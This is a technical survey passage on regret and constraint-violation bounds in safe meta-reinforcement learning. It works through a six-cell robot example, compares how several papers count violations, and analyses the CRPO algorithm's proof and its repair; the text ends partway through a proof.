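# Bounds on regret and constraint violation in safe meta-reinforcement learning

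## Constrained tasks, meta-learning and what counts as a violation

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm, such as how often a robot may hit an obstacle. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent practises on many related tasks so that it needs little practice on the next one. Safe meta-reinforcement learning combines the two, so a delivery robot that has worked in twenty buildings should learn to work in another quickly and with few collisions.

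Theorems in this field bound how much less reward the agent earns than it would under the best behaviour that respects the limits, and how far it breaks those limits. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first bounds on both for agents that learn across tasks. Three later works concern safety during the learning itself: Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*; Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *All-Time Safety and Sample-Efficient Meta Update for Online Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning*; and Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. The four works count violations differently, so a learning run that meets one standard can fail another badly.

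### One task and its limits

The standard model of a task with limits is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which an agent maximises expected reward while keeping each expected total cost under a limit. For example, suppose a robot moves on a floor of six cells, arranged in two rows of three. It starts at the bottom left and has to reach a charging station at the bottom right, and the cell between them is wet. The cells are the states $s$, and the moves up, down, left and right are the actions $a$. A transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of landing in cell $s'$ after move $a$ from cell $s$; on this floor every move succeeds. The robot earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the station, and each move that ends in the wet cell incurs a cost of 1. A discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, multiplies any reward or cost that comes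 after $m$ earlier moves by $\gamma^m$, so early events weigh more than late ones.

The straight route takes two moves and earns 0.9, but it incurs a cost of 1 because the robot enters the patch on its first move. The detour along the top row takes four moves, earns $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and incurs no cost.

A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to each action in each state. Write $c_0$ for the reward function and $c_1,\dots,c_p$ for the cost functions. The expected totals under $\pi$ are

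$$J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\gamma^m c_i(s_m,a_m)\Big],$$

and the same expectation from one particular state onward is the value of that state. With a limit $d_i$ on each cost, the problem reads

$$\max_\pi J_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\le d_i,\quad i=1,\dots,p.$$

In words: earn as much as possible on average without exceeding any limit on average. (Some papers flip the sign and require a constraint value to stay above a threshold. The content is the same.)

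Suppose the expected cost on the floor plan is limited to 0.2. A robot that takes the straight route with probability $q$, and the detour otherwise, has expected cost $q$ and expected reward $0.729+0.171q$. Its best choice within the limit is $q=0.2$, which gives an expected reward of about 0.763. The best policy here is random, and Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that the optimal policy in a CMDP may have to be. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a policy can fully satisfy it and still drive through the wet patch on an average of one trip in five.

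Khattar and colleagues work with softmax policies, which turn a table of scores $\theta(s,a)$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta(s,a'))}.$$

The robot is more likely to choose an action with a higher score. For example, if "right" has score 0 and "up" has score $\ln 4$, and we ignore the two moves that run into a wall, the robot goes right with probability $1/(1+4)=0.2$. An action with a finite score never has a probability of exactly zero.

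Where a policy spends its time matters as well. The discounted state-visitation distribution is

$$\nu^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\gamma^m\,P(s_m=s\mid\pi),$$

the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$. For the best policy on the floor plan it puts 0.1 on the starting cell, 0.018 on the wet patch and about 0.69 on the station, with the rest along the top row. Expected totals follow by multiplication, $J_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,c_i(s,a)$. The expected cost, for example, comes out as $10\times 0.1\times 0.2=0.2$, as it should. Efroni and colleagues use a counterpart for tasks of fixed length, the occupancy measure, because reward and costs are linear in it and a CMDP then becomes a linear programme.

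The last ingredient is a way to say how far apart two policies are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi$ to $\phi$ in state $s$ is

$$D_{KL}(\pi\mid\phi)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\phi(a\mid s)},$$

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when $\pi$ picks the actions. In the starting cell, the divergence from the best policy (0.2 right, 0.8 up) to an even split is $0.2\ln 0.4+0.8\ln 1.6\approx 0.19$. To a policy that never goes right it is infinite, because that policy rules out something the best one does. Khattar and colleagues therefore consider only starting policies that give every action at least some fixed positive probability. To compare whole policies they average the divergence over states, with the optimal policy's visitation distribution as weights. The average of that number over many tasks is their measure of how similar the tasks are.

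### A sequence of tasks

The robot now meets $T$ buildings in turn. Each is a CMDP with the same states and actions but its own rewards, transitions, costs and limits. For example, the wet patch may be elsewhere, the floor more slippery or the owner stricter. In task $t$, a within-task algorithm starts from a policy $\pi_{t,0}$, makes $M$ policy updates with step size $\alpha_t$, and returns a policy $\hat\pi_t$. The step size controls how far each update moves the policy. Khattar and colleagues use constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO) as the within-task algorithm. CRPO raises reward when the limits hold and otherwise lowers a cost that exceeds its limit.

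The meta-learner is the outer procedure that chooses $\pi_{t,0}$ and $\alpha_t$ for each new task based on earlier tasks. In this framework, "meta-learning" refers only to that choice. If most buildings have their wet patch in the bottom row, a starting policy that favours the top row needs little adjustment by the within-task algorithm.

Two averages measure success. The task-averaged optimality gap (TAOG) and the task-averaged constraint violation (TACV) are

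$$\bar R_0=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_{t,0}(\pi_t^*)-\mathbb{E}[J_{t,0}(\hat\pi_t)]\big),\qquad \bar R_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}[J_{t,i}(\hat\pi_t)]-d_{t,i}\big),$$

where $\pi_t^*$ is the best policy that respects the limits of task $t$, and the expectation runs over the randomness of the algorithm and the environment. Both formulas contain only the returned policies, and both add up signed differences.

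Xu and Zhu, and Ni and Kamgarpour, instead draw tasks from a probability distribution and separate training from testing. Ni and Kamgarpour train in a simulator, where violations harm nobody, and only the test task is real.

### Regret against a fixed choice and against a moving one

The mathematics behind the meta-learner comes from online learning, the study of repeated choices whose losses come to light only afterwards. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, use a typical protocol: in each round the learner picks an action, and then an adversary reveals a cost function and a constraint function. Since nobody can choose perfectly in advance, theorems bound regret, the loss in excess of some comparison. If the learner picks $x_t$ and then incurs loss $f_t(x_t)$, static and dynamic regret are

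$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t)-\min_x\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\psi_t).$$

Static regret compares the learner with the best single choice in hindsight, dynamic regret with a sequence $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_T$ that may change every round.

A three-round example shows the difference between static and dynamic regret. Let $x_t$ be the probability that the robot's starting policy goes right in building $t$. Suppose the best values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, with a much looser limit in the third building, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. A learner that starts at 0.5 and then copies the previous building's best value plays 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Its losses are 0.09, 0 and 0.36, which total 0.45. The best fixed choice is 0.4, which has a total loss of $0.04+0.04+0.16=0.24$, so the learner's static regret is $0.45-0.24=0.21$. Its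 dynamic regret is 0.45, because a sequence that plays the best value in every building has zero loss. A learner that played 0.4 throughout would have zero static regret, even though it would miss the best value in every building.

In the meta-learning setting, the choice in each round is a starting policy $\phi$, and the loss is the weighted KL divergence from the optimal policy of the task just finished to $\phi$. Small static regret then means that the meta-learner did almost as well as the best single starting policy for all the tasks. This is a sensible target while the tasks resemble one another, but a poor one once they drift. Dynamic regret suits drift better because it compares the learner with a changing sequence of policies, though its bounds grow with the total distance that sequence moves. Research on dynamic regret continues in online learning, where *On the Dynamic Regret of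 Following the Regularized Leader* (Mhaisen and Iosifidis, 2025) showed that a classic method thought to adapt slowly to change can recover the known dynamic bounds.

TAOG compares each returned policy with the optimum of its own task, so the comparator already changes from task to task. Static regret applies one level down, to the choice of starting point.

### The same run under different counts

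Take two buildings, one the mirror image of the other, both with a limit of 0.2. In each the within-task algorithm runs four policies and returns the last. Their expected costs are invented:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 (returned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Building B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The returned policy is 0.1 over the limit in building A and 0.1 under it in building B, so TACV is zero. The policy in A goes through the patch more often than the limit allows and earns 0.017 more than the best policy that meets the limit, while the policy in B is too cautious and earns 0.017 less, so TAOG is also zero. The run is therefore perfect on both standard averages. Counting only the excess and ignoring the slack gives an average violation of 0.05 over the two buildings. Measuring each building separately gives a violation of 0.1 in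 A, which the slack in B does not offset.

None of this covers the six policies that the robot ran along the way. Three of the eight policies exceed the limit, and the first one in A sends the robot through the patch on three trips out of five. That would hardly matter in a simulator, but it is most of the danger on a physical robot. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore define safe exploration as the requirement that every policy the algorithm runs in the test task respects the limits, and the run fails by that definition. Work on online learning outside reinforcement learning has moved in the same direction. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) objects that long-term measures of violation allow unsafe individual rounds, and it requires zero violation in every round. Its guarantee holds only if the constraints change slowly, because no meaningful bound is possible after an abrupt change.

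Adding up all eight policies does not settle the matter either, because the sum still depends on what happens to the slack. Efroni and colleagues gave the two standard definitions, for a single task over $K$ episodes with policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$:

$$\max_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_i(\pi_k)-d_i\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_i(\pi_k)-d_i\big]_+,\qquad [x]_+=\max\{0,x\}.$$

Later authors call the signed version weak and the positive-part version strong. In the example, the signed sum over the eight policies is zero, while the positive parts add up to $0.4+0.1+0.3=0.8$. A bound on the strong sum implies the same bound on the weak sum, but the converse does not hold.

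This matters in practice because primal-dual methods, a popular family of algorithms, behave like the example. They give each constraint a penalty weight, which they raise after a violation and lower when there is slack. The policy then tends to oscillate across the limit, and only the average settles down. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that such an algorithm can have zero weak regret while being unsafe in every second episode, and they observed the effect in small experiments. They remark that driving very carefully next time does not make up for crashing a car into a wall. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give automated anaesthesia as a case where a few severe violations can do irreversible harm.

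A strong bound also limits how many episodes can have a violation of a given size. If $n$ episodes each exceed the limit by at least $\varepsilon$, the strong sum is at least $n\varepsilon$, so $n$ is at most the sum divided by $\varepsilon$. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) use this in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* to show that, under a strong bound of order $\sqrt K$, the fraction of episodes with a violation of $\varepsilon$ or more goes to zero as $K$ grows. In the example, the strong sum is 0.8, so at most two policies can exceed the limit by 0.3 or more, and two do. The weak sum, which is zero, gives no such limit on the number of violations.

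Strong bounds took longer to prove for algorithms that need less computation. Efroni and colleagues obtained order $\sqrt K$ in 2020, but only with methods that solve a large linear programme in each episode. They proved weak bounds for their primal-dual methods and left open whether strong ones were possible. The 2023 algorithm reached $\sqrt K$ given a policy known in advance to be strictly safe. The 2024 algorithm dropped that requirement, but its bound grows as $K^{0.93}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the average violation allowed by that bound takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a $\sqrt K$ bound. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) brought the rate back to $\sqrt K$. Zuo and colleagues have since kept strong violation nearly constant however long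 the learning lasts, with strong reward regret of order $K^{5/6}$. Their algorithm aims for a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes the margin as its estimates improve. Under strong counting, the margin has to keep pace with the error in each episode as both shrink, while weak counting only requires the margins to outweigh the errors in total. All of these results concern a single task, and none carries over automatically to an average over many tasks.

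Guarantees also differ in how they treat the randomness of the learning algorithm. The 0.1 for building B's returned policy might itself be an average over reruns of the algorithm, which returns the pure detour, at cost 0, nine times in ten and the straight route, at cost 1, one time in ten. A guarantee in expectation would then hold, since 0.1 is below the limit of 0.2, but a guarantee that the returned policy respects the limit with probability 95% would fail, because one run in ten produces a robot that goes through the patch on every trip. TACV is stated in expectation. Ni and Kamgarpour prove their guarantee with high probability. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) does too, and it requires the constraint to hold in every round and compares the learner with the best safe action in hindsight.

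Even with certainty about the policy, a limit on expected cost does not limit the cost of any single trip. The robot that crosses the patch on one trip in five has an expected cost of 0.2. A second robot, on one trip in fifty, drives into the patch on its first move and stays stuck there. Being stuck costs $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, so its expected cost is also $10/50=0.2$, and a CMDP with that limit does not distinguish between them. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) instead scores a policy by the probability that the whole trajectory stays safe, which is 0.8 for the first robot and 0.98 for the second. Discounting loosens the expected-cost limit further. A robot that crosses the patch once on every trip, but only on its 21st move, has an expected cost of $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$ and meets the limit. The trajectory score also gives late accidents less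 weight, because its discount is a chance that the episode ends at each step.

Yuan and colleagues constrain individual actions. They apply a mask to the learned policy that reduces the probability of unsafe actions to a sufficiently small value. On the floor plan, the mask would nearly forbid the first step to the right, and the robot would lose most of the 0.034 in reward that it gained from the coin toss.

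The guarantees of the four works differ on each of these points, and two entries in the table need qualification. Xu and Zhu's theorem has an adjustable tolerance. At the strictest setting, no adapted policy exceeds a limit, while a looser setting allows a bounded excess but makes the comparison on reward more demanding. Ni and Kamgarpour note that the guarantee also assumes the test task is known.

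| Work | Policies counted | Can slack offset excess? | Tasks covered | Certainty | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | The one returned in each task | Yes | Average over $T$ tasks | In expectation | Expected total cost |
| Xu and Zhu | Every adapted policy | No | Every task in the family | Certain, if the task is known | Expected total cost |
| Yuan and colleagues | Every policy, after masking | No | Each task as it arrives | Unsafe actions keep a small probability | Individual actions |
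| Ni and Kamgarpour | Every policy run in the test task | No | A new task from the distribution | With high probability | Expected total cost |

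## The violation bound for a single task

Khattar and colleagues derive their bounds on TAOG and TACV from a single-task theorem about CRPO, the algorithm they use within each task. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) introduced CRPO as a simpler alternative to primal-dual methods. The theorem bounds how much less reward the returned policy earns than the best policy, and how far the returned policy exceeds a limit. Both bounds can shrink when learning starts closer to the best policy, but their proofs have little in common, and the violation bound depends on a tolerance that the user has to set in advance.

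### How CRPO works

CRPO makes $M$ updates to a softmax policy. At update $m$, with current policy $\pi_m$, it does the following:

1. It estimates the action values $Q_i(s,a)$, the expected total reward ($i=0$) or cost ($i\ge 1$) of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_m$ afterwards.
2. It averages these into an estimate of each expected cost $J_i(\pi_m)$ and checks whether the estimate is at most $d_i+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the tolerance.
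3. If every cost passes, it marks $\pi_m$ as eligible and takes one step to raise reward. Otherwise it picks any cost that failed and takes one step to lower it.

At the end it returns one eligible policy, drawn at random with equal chances.

Each step follows the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a change by its effect on the policy's probabilities. For a table of scores, a reward step adds $\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}Q_0(s,a)$ to each score $\theta(s,a)$, and a cost step subtracts $\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}Q_i(s,a)$. A reward step therefore changes the probabilities to

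$$\pi_{m+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_m(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha Q_0(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z_m(s)},$$

where $Z_m(s)$ makes them add up to one.

Suppose the robot on the six-cell floor has already learned every move except the first, where it goes right with probability $q$ and up otherwise. As before, going right earns 0.9 at a cost of 1, going up earns 0.729 at no cost, and the limit is 0.2. Let the tolerance be 0.05 and the step size 0.1, so that $\alpha/(1-\gamma)=1$, and start from $q=0.5$. The expected cost equals $q$, so it exceeds the limit plus the tolerance, 0.25. CRPO therefore takes a cost step, which lowers the score of "right" by 1 and reduces $q$ to 0.269. This is still above 0.25, so a second cost step reduces $q$ to 0.119. CRPO then switches to reward steps. Each raises the score of "right" by only 0.171 more than that of "up", so $q$ rises slowly through 0.138, 0.160, 0.184,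 0.211 and 0.241. The next reward step takes $q$ to 0.274, above 0.25 again, and one cost step brings it back to 0.122.

Seven of these ten policies pass, and CRPO returns one of them. The seven have an average cost of 0.168, and the worst exceeds the limit by 0.041.

Like primal-dual methods, CRPO crosses the limit repeatedly, but it has no penalty weights. Xu and colleagues argue that a penalty weight can take a long time to return to zero once the policy is back within the limit, whereas CRPO switches at once. In their simulations of a cart that balances a pole and of a two-link pendulum, each with two costs, CRPO's costs dropped below the limits much faster than the primal-dual method's. The primal-dual method also needed more tuning, because the best step size for its penalty weights was 0.005 in one task and 0.0005 in the other.

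### From one update to the bound

Write $D_m$ for the KL divergence from the best policy $\pi^*$ to $\pi_m$, averaged with the visitation weights $\nu^*$ of $\pi^*$. If the action values are exact and no single move has a reward or cost above 1, a reward step satisfies

$$J_0(\pi^*)-J_0(\pi_m)\;\le\;\frac{D_m-D_{m+1}}{\alpha}+\frac{2\alpha|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The left side is the reward that $\pi_m$ gives up. To derive the inequality, Xu and colleagues start from a standard identity,

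$$J_0(\pi^*)-J_0(\pi_m)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\nu^*(s)\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\big(Q_0(s,a)-V_0(s)\big),$$

where $V_0(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under $\pi_m$. The update rule, solved for the action value, gives $\frac{Q_0}{1-\gamma}=\frac1\alpha\ln\frac{\pi_{m+1}Z_m}{\pi_m}$. Substituting this into the identity produces two log-ratios whose averages are $D_m$ and $D_{m+1}$. What remains is the average of $\ln Z_m-\frac{\alpha V_0}{1-\gamma}$, divided by $\alpha$, and the last term of the inequality bounds it.

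A policy can earn much less reward than the best policy only if the next update moves it much closer to the best policy, apart from an error that grows with the step size. This error appears in the example, where the first cost step cuts the divergence in the starting cell from 0.193 to 0.013, but the second overshoots and raises it to 0.027.

The same inequality holds for a cost step, with $J_i(\pi_m)-J_i(\pi^*)$ on the left. A policy that fails the check has a higher cost than $\pi^*$, so lowering that cost also moves the policy towards $\pi^*$. CRPO can therefore alternate between reward and cost steps without undoing its progress towards $\pi^*$.

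Now add up all $M$ updates. Let $P$ be the set of updates whose policy passed and $F$ the set whose policy failed, and let $i_m$ be the cost that CRPO lowered at update $m$. In the sum, each $D_m$ cancels against the one before it. Only $D_0-D_M$ is left, which is at most $D_0$:

$$\sum_{m\in P}\big(J_0(\pi^*)-J_0(\pi_m)\big)+\sum_{m\in F}\big(J_{i_m}(\pi_m)-J_{i_m}(\pi^*)\big)\le\frac{D_0}{\alpha}+\frac{2\alpha M|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}=\frac{MB}{2},$$

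$$\text{where}\quad B=\frac{2D_0}{\alpha M}+\frac{4\alpha|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The starting policy appears in $B$ only through $D_0$, because the intermediate terms cancel. A meta-learner can therefore adjust only two quantities, $D_0$ and the step size.

Each term in the second sum is larger than $\eta$, because a failed policy costs more than $d_i+\eta$ and the best policy costs at most $d_i$. If the tolerance is at least $B$, it follows that

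$$\sum_{m\in P}\big(J_0(\pi^*)-J_0(\pi_m)\big)+\eta|F|\le\frac{MB}{2}\le\frac{\eta M}{2}.$$

If every policy had failed, the left side would be $\eta M$, which is too large, so at least one policy passes. If the passing policies have a lower average reward than $\pi^*$, then fewer than half of the policies failed. At least $M/2$ policies therefore passed, and since their total shortfall is at most $MB/2$, their average shortfall is at most $B$. Otherwise, the average reward of the passing policies is at least that of $\pi^*$. In both cases, the expected reward of the returned policy is at most $B$ below the optimum.

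The best step size gives $B=\sqrt{32D_0|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3M)}$. Quadrupling the number of updates $M$ halves the bound, and halving the starting policy's divergence $D_0$ halves the number of updates needed for the same guarantee. The constants are large. In the example, $D_0$ is only 0.019 because the starting cell has a weight of 0.1, yet a bound of 0.1 takes about 1.5 million updates. Much of that number comes from slack in the proof. With exact action values, Hoeffding's lemma replaces the second term of $B$ with $\alpha/(4(1-\gamma)^4)$, which does not depend on the size of the table. About 39,000 updates are then enough.

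Xu and colleagues also prove a version for policies represented by a two-layer neural network. It depends on $M$ in the same way but adds an error that scales as the network's width to the power $-1/8$, so halving that error requires a network 256 times as wide.

### What the violation half guarantees

The bound on violation holds because CRPO returns only policies that passed the check. With exact action values, none of these policies exceeds a limit by more than $\eta$. Setting $\eta=B$ gives $\mathbb{E}[J_i(\hat\pi)]-d_i\le B$, the form that Khattar and colleagues use. A method that generated policies at random and kept those within the tolerance would satisfy the same bound, as long as it found any. The long derivation is needed here only to show that CRPO finds some when $\eta$ is at least $B$.

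That condition is awkward because $B$ contains the divergence $D_0$, which measures the distance to the policy the algorithm is looking for. The detailed version of the theorem in Xu and colleagues includes $D_0$ in the formula for $\eta$, while the short version absorbs it into the order notation. A user can substitute an upper bound for $D_0$. For instance, if the robot starts by choosing among its four moves with equal probability, $D_0$ is at most $\ln 4\approx 1.39$.

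Such a substitute weakens only the violation bound. If the true $D_0$ is 0.019, the reward bound is still $B$ evaluated at that value, however large the tolerance, but the violation bound stays at $\eta$. With the best step size for each value of $D_0$, a tolerance based on 1.39 is about 8.5 times as large as one based on 0.019. A better starting policy therefore improves the reward guarantee automatically, but it improves the violation guarantee only if the user knows that the policy is better and lowers the tolerance to match.

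The tolerance may matter less in practice than in the theorem. Xu and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 10 on the pendulum and got almost identical learning curves, although the theorem allows twenty times as much constraint violation at 10 as at 0.5.

The violation bound excludes policies that failed the check. In the example, these include the starting policy, which sends the robot through the wet patch on every second trip. CRPO must run a policy before rejecting it, because it estimates action values from moves made under the current policy. The theorem requires roughly $M$ rounds of estimation per update, so a failed policy runs for about as long as one that passes.

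The proof guarantees that at least half of the policies pass if the passing policies earn less than $\pi^*$ on average. But they can earn more, because the tolerance lets them incur more cost than $\pi^*$ may. On the floor plan, an eligible policy can earn up to $0.171\eta$ more than $\pi^*$. Substituting this into the last inequality gives $\eta|F|\le\eta M/2+0.171\eta|P|$, so at least 42% of the policies pass. The guaranteed share is much smaller in a task where loosening the cost limit slightly increases the achievable reward a lot.

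The summed inequality also limits the total excess cost of the failed policies, though the theorem does not use this. On the floor plan, the total is at most $0.67\eta M$. Since a well-chosen $\eta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, the total grows no faster than $\sqrt M$, the same order as the better strong bounds for single tasks. Because only the sum is limited, the first few policies can still be as dangerous as the starting policy. If there are several costs, the sum covers only the one that CRPO selected to lower each time.

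### The gap in the proof and Assumption 4

When action values are estimated from samples, a policy can pass the check even though its true cost is above $d_i+\eta$. The expected excess of the returned policy is then at most $\eta$ plus the average estimation error over the passing policies. To bound that average, Xu and colleagues divide the total error over all $M$ updates by the number of passing policies, which they take to be at least $M/2$. Their lemma proves this minimum only when the passing policies have lower reward than $\pi^*$. If they have higher reward, there might be very few of them, and the bound on the average no longer follows.

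Khattar and colleagues report in an appendix that a step in the original proof is invalid, and they add an assumption to repair it. They do not name the step, but the division is where the proof uses a count that it has not established. Their Assumption 4 requires

$$\sum_{m\in P}\big(J_0(\pi^*)-J_0(\pi_m)\big)\ge c_J\quad\text{for some } c_J\in\big(-\tfrac12\alpha\eta M,\,0\big].$$

This rules out runs in which the passing policies together earn at least $\frac12\alpha\eta M$ more than $\pi^*$ would. Then at least $(\frac12-\kappa)M$ policies pass, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and $\frac12$. The violation bound becomes $\eta + 2\sqrt{(1-\gamma)|S||A|}\,/\,((1-2\kappa)\sqrt M)$, and its second term grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches $\frac12$.

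The floor plan suggests that the assumption is not mild, although Khattar and colleagues consider it so because the comparison is with an optimal policy. In a long run with small steps, reward steps push $q$ up to $0.2+\eta$ and cost steps push it back, so $q$ stays close to that value. About 85% of the policies pass, and each earns nearly $0.171\eta$ more than $\pi^*$, for a total of about $0.15\eta M$. The assumption allows less than $0.5\alpha\eta M$, so it fails unless the step size $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.3. Xu and colleagues prescribe a step size below 0.01 on this floor. The factor $\alpha$ seems to be a slip, since the repaired proof also works without it, and the assumption holds on this floor once the factor is removed.

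The violation can also be bounded without the assumption. Xu and colleagues choose the number of estimation rounds so that, with high probability, the error at each update is at most $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)|S||A|/M}$. With only slightly more rounds, this bound holds with high probability for every cost at every update simultaneously, and therefore for whichever policy CRPO returns. The violation is then at most $\eta$ plus the error bound, however few policies passed.

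In the version of the bound that Khattar and colleagues prove for estimated values, the formula for $\eta$ has extra terms of order $1/\sqrt M$. Neither repair removes these terms, and no starting policy can reduce them because they do not contain $D_0$.

### Later single-task methods

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) lists CRPO among the primal methods, which work on the constrained problem directly, without penalty weights. Several stronger guarantees have come from changing the algorithm instead of refining the CRPO proof.

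The method of Stradi and colleagues is the most similar to CRPO. It has penalty weights, but each is zero while the estimated cost is within its limit and a fixed high value otherwise. Their $\sqrt K$ bound on strong violation covers the policy in every episode, including those that CRPO would not count.

Other work removes the random draw at the end. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, point out that low regret does not ensure that the policies converge to an optimal one, and give a primal-dual algorithm whose policies do. In a small test problem, their algorithm settled while the baselines kept oscillating and violating the constraint. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reviews earlier primal-dual methods whose last policy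 provably converges. Some of them assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfy the constraints with a margin. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) continues the work on convergence of the last policy.

A meta-learner cannot simply replace CRPO with one of these methods. Khattar and colleagues note that their framework could use other single-task algorithms if those algorithms' guarantees showed explicitly how they depend on the starting policy and the step size. In CRPO's bound, that dependence is the term $2D_0/(\alpha M)$.

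## Averaging over tasks when the optimal policies are known

A meta-learner reduces CRPO's average bound if it finds starting policies with a smaller divergence $D_0$, averaged over tasks. This would be easy if the agent were given each task's optimal policy as soon as the task ended. Real agents don't get that information, but Khattar and colleagues assume it in their first result, Lemma 1, which isolates the value of similarity between tasks from the effect of estimation errors.

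### Regret bounds as losses

The method comes from online learning with convex losses. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, studied an agent that faces $T$ tasks in turn, each with $m$ rounds. Within a task, the agent runs online gradient descent: it starts at a point $\phi$ and after each round takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the latest loss. If no loss has a slope above $G$, the regret on task $t$ satisfies

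$$R_t\le\frac{\lVert\theta_t^*-\phi\rVert^2}{2\alpha}+\alpha G^2m,$$

where $\theta_t^*$ is the best fixed choice for that task in hindsight. The right side depends on the starting point only through its squared distance from $\theta_t^*$. An outer learner can therefore treat the right side as a loss of its own, which it incurs when it picks $\phi$ and can compute once the task is over. The losses inside the task may be complicated, but the outer loss is a simple quadratic, and the average of the past $\theta_t^*$ is a good choice for the next start.

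Let $V^2$ be the average squared distance of the $\theta_t^*$ from their mean, and let $D$ be the radius of the search space. With many tasks and a suitable step size, the average regret per task is of order $GV\sqrt m$, compared with $GD\sqrt m$ for an agent that learns each task from scratch. If $V$ is a tenth of $D$, the bound is ten times smaller. More tasks cannot reduce it further, because even the best common starting point has an average squared distance of $V^2$ from the $\theta_t^*$. Khodak and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a constant.

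They tested the idea on 812 small text-classification tasks whose losses really are convex. With 32 training samples per label, the best parameters for all the tasks lay within a region of radius 0.32 inside a search space of radius 1. Starting from the average of past solutions gave lower regret than starting from the latest solution, especially when each task had few samples.

The general version is average regret-upper-bound analysis (ARUBA), from Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar's *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (2019). Let $x$ stand for everything the outer learner chooses, such as the start and the step size, and let $U_t(x)$ be any upper bound on the regret in task $t$. An outer learner with low regret on the sequence $U_1,\dots,U_T$ then guarantees

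$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_t(x_t)\le\min_x\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_t(x)+\frac{\text{outer regret}}{T}.$$

This inequality requires only a valid bound for each task and an outer learner that can handle the bounds. The tasks themselves need not be convex, so the method can work for CMDPs, where expected reward and cost are not convex functions of the policy. CRPO supplies the bound for each task, which depends on the starting policy through a KL divergence that is convex in that policy.

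The two papers measure task similarity differently, and only one measure carries over to policies. The first paper's main theorem uses the largest distance between the solutions of any two tasks. The ARUBA paper uses the average deviation $V$, which a few unusual tasks barely affect. With KL divergence, the largest distance would usually be useless. If the best policy in one building always goes up from the starting cell and the best policy in another always goes right, the divergence between them is infinite. For the same reason, a meta-learner for policies cannot start from the previous task's solution. Khattar and colleagues therefore use an average, although they write it as $D^*$, the symbol the first paper uses for the largest distance.

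### The proof of Lemma 1

Write $D_t(\phi)$ for the value of $D_0$ in task $t$ when CRPO starts from policy $\phi$, that is, the weighted KL divergence from the task's optimal policy to $\phi$. Task similarity is the smallest average of these divergences that a single start can achieve:

$$D^{*2}=\min_\phi\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t(\phi).$$

Let $\phi^*$ be the start that achieves it, and abbreviate $K=|S||A|/(1-\gamma)^3$. If action values are exact and every task uses the same step size $\alpha$, averaging CRPO's bound over the tasks gives

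$$\bar R_i\le\frac{2}{\alpha M}\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t(\phi_t)+4\alpha K,$$

for the optimality gap ($i=0$) and for every constraint ($i\ge1$). Here $\phi_t$ is the start that the meta-learner chose for task $t$.

The next step adds and subtracts the cost of the best common start, exactly as in the proof by Khodak and colleagues:

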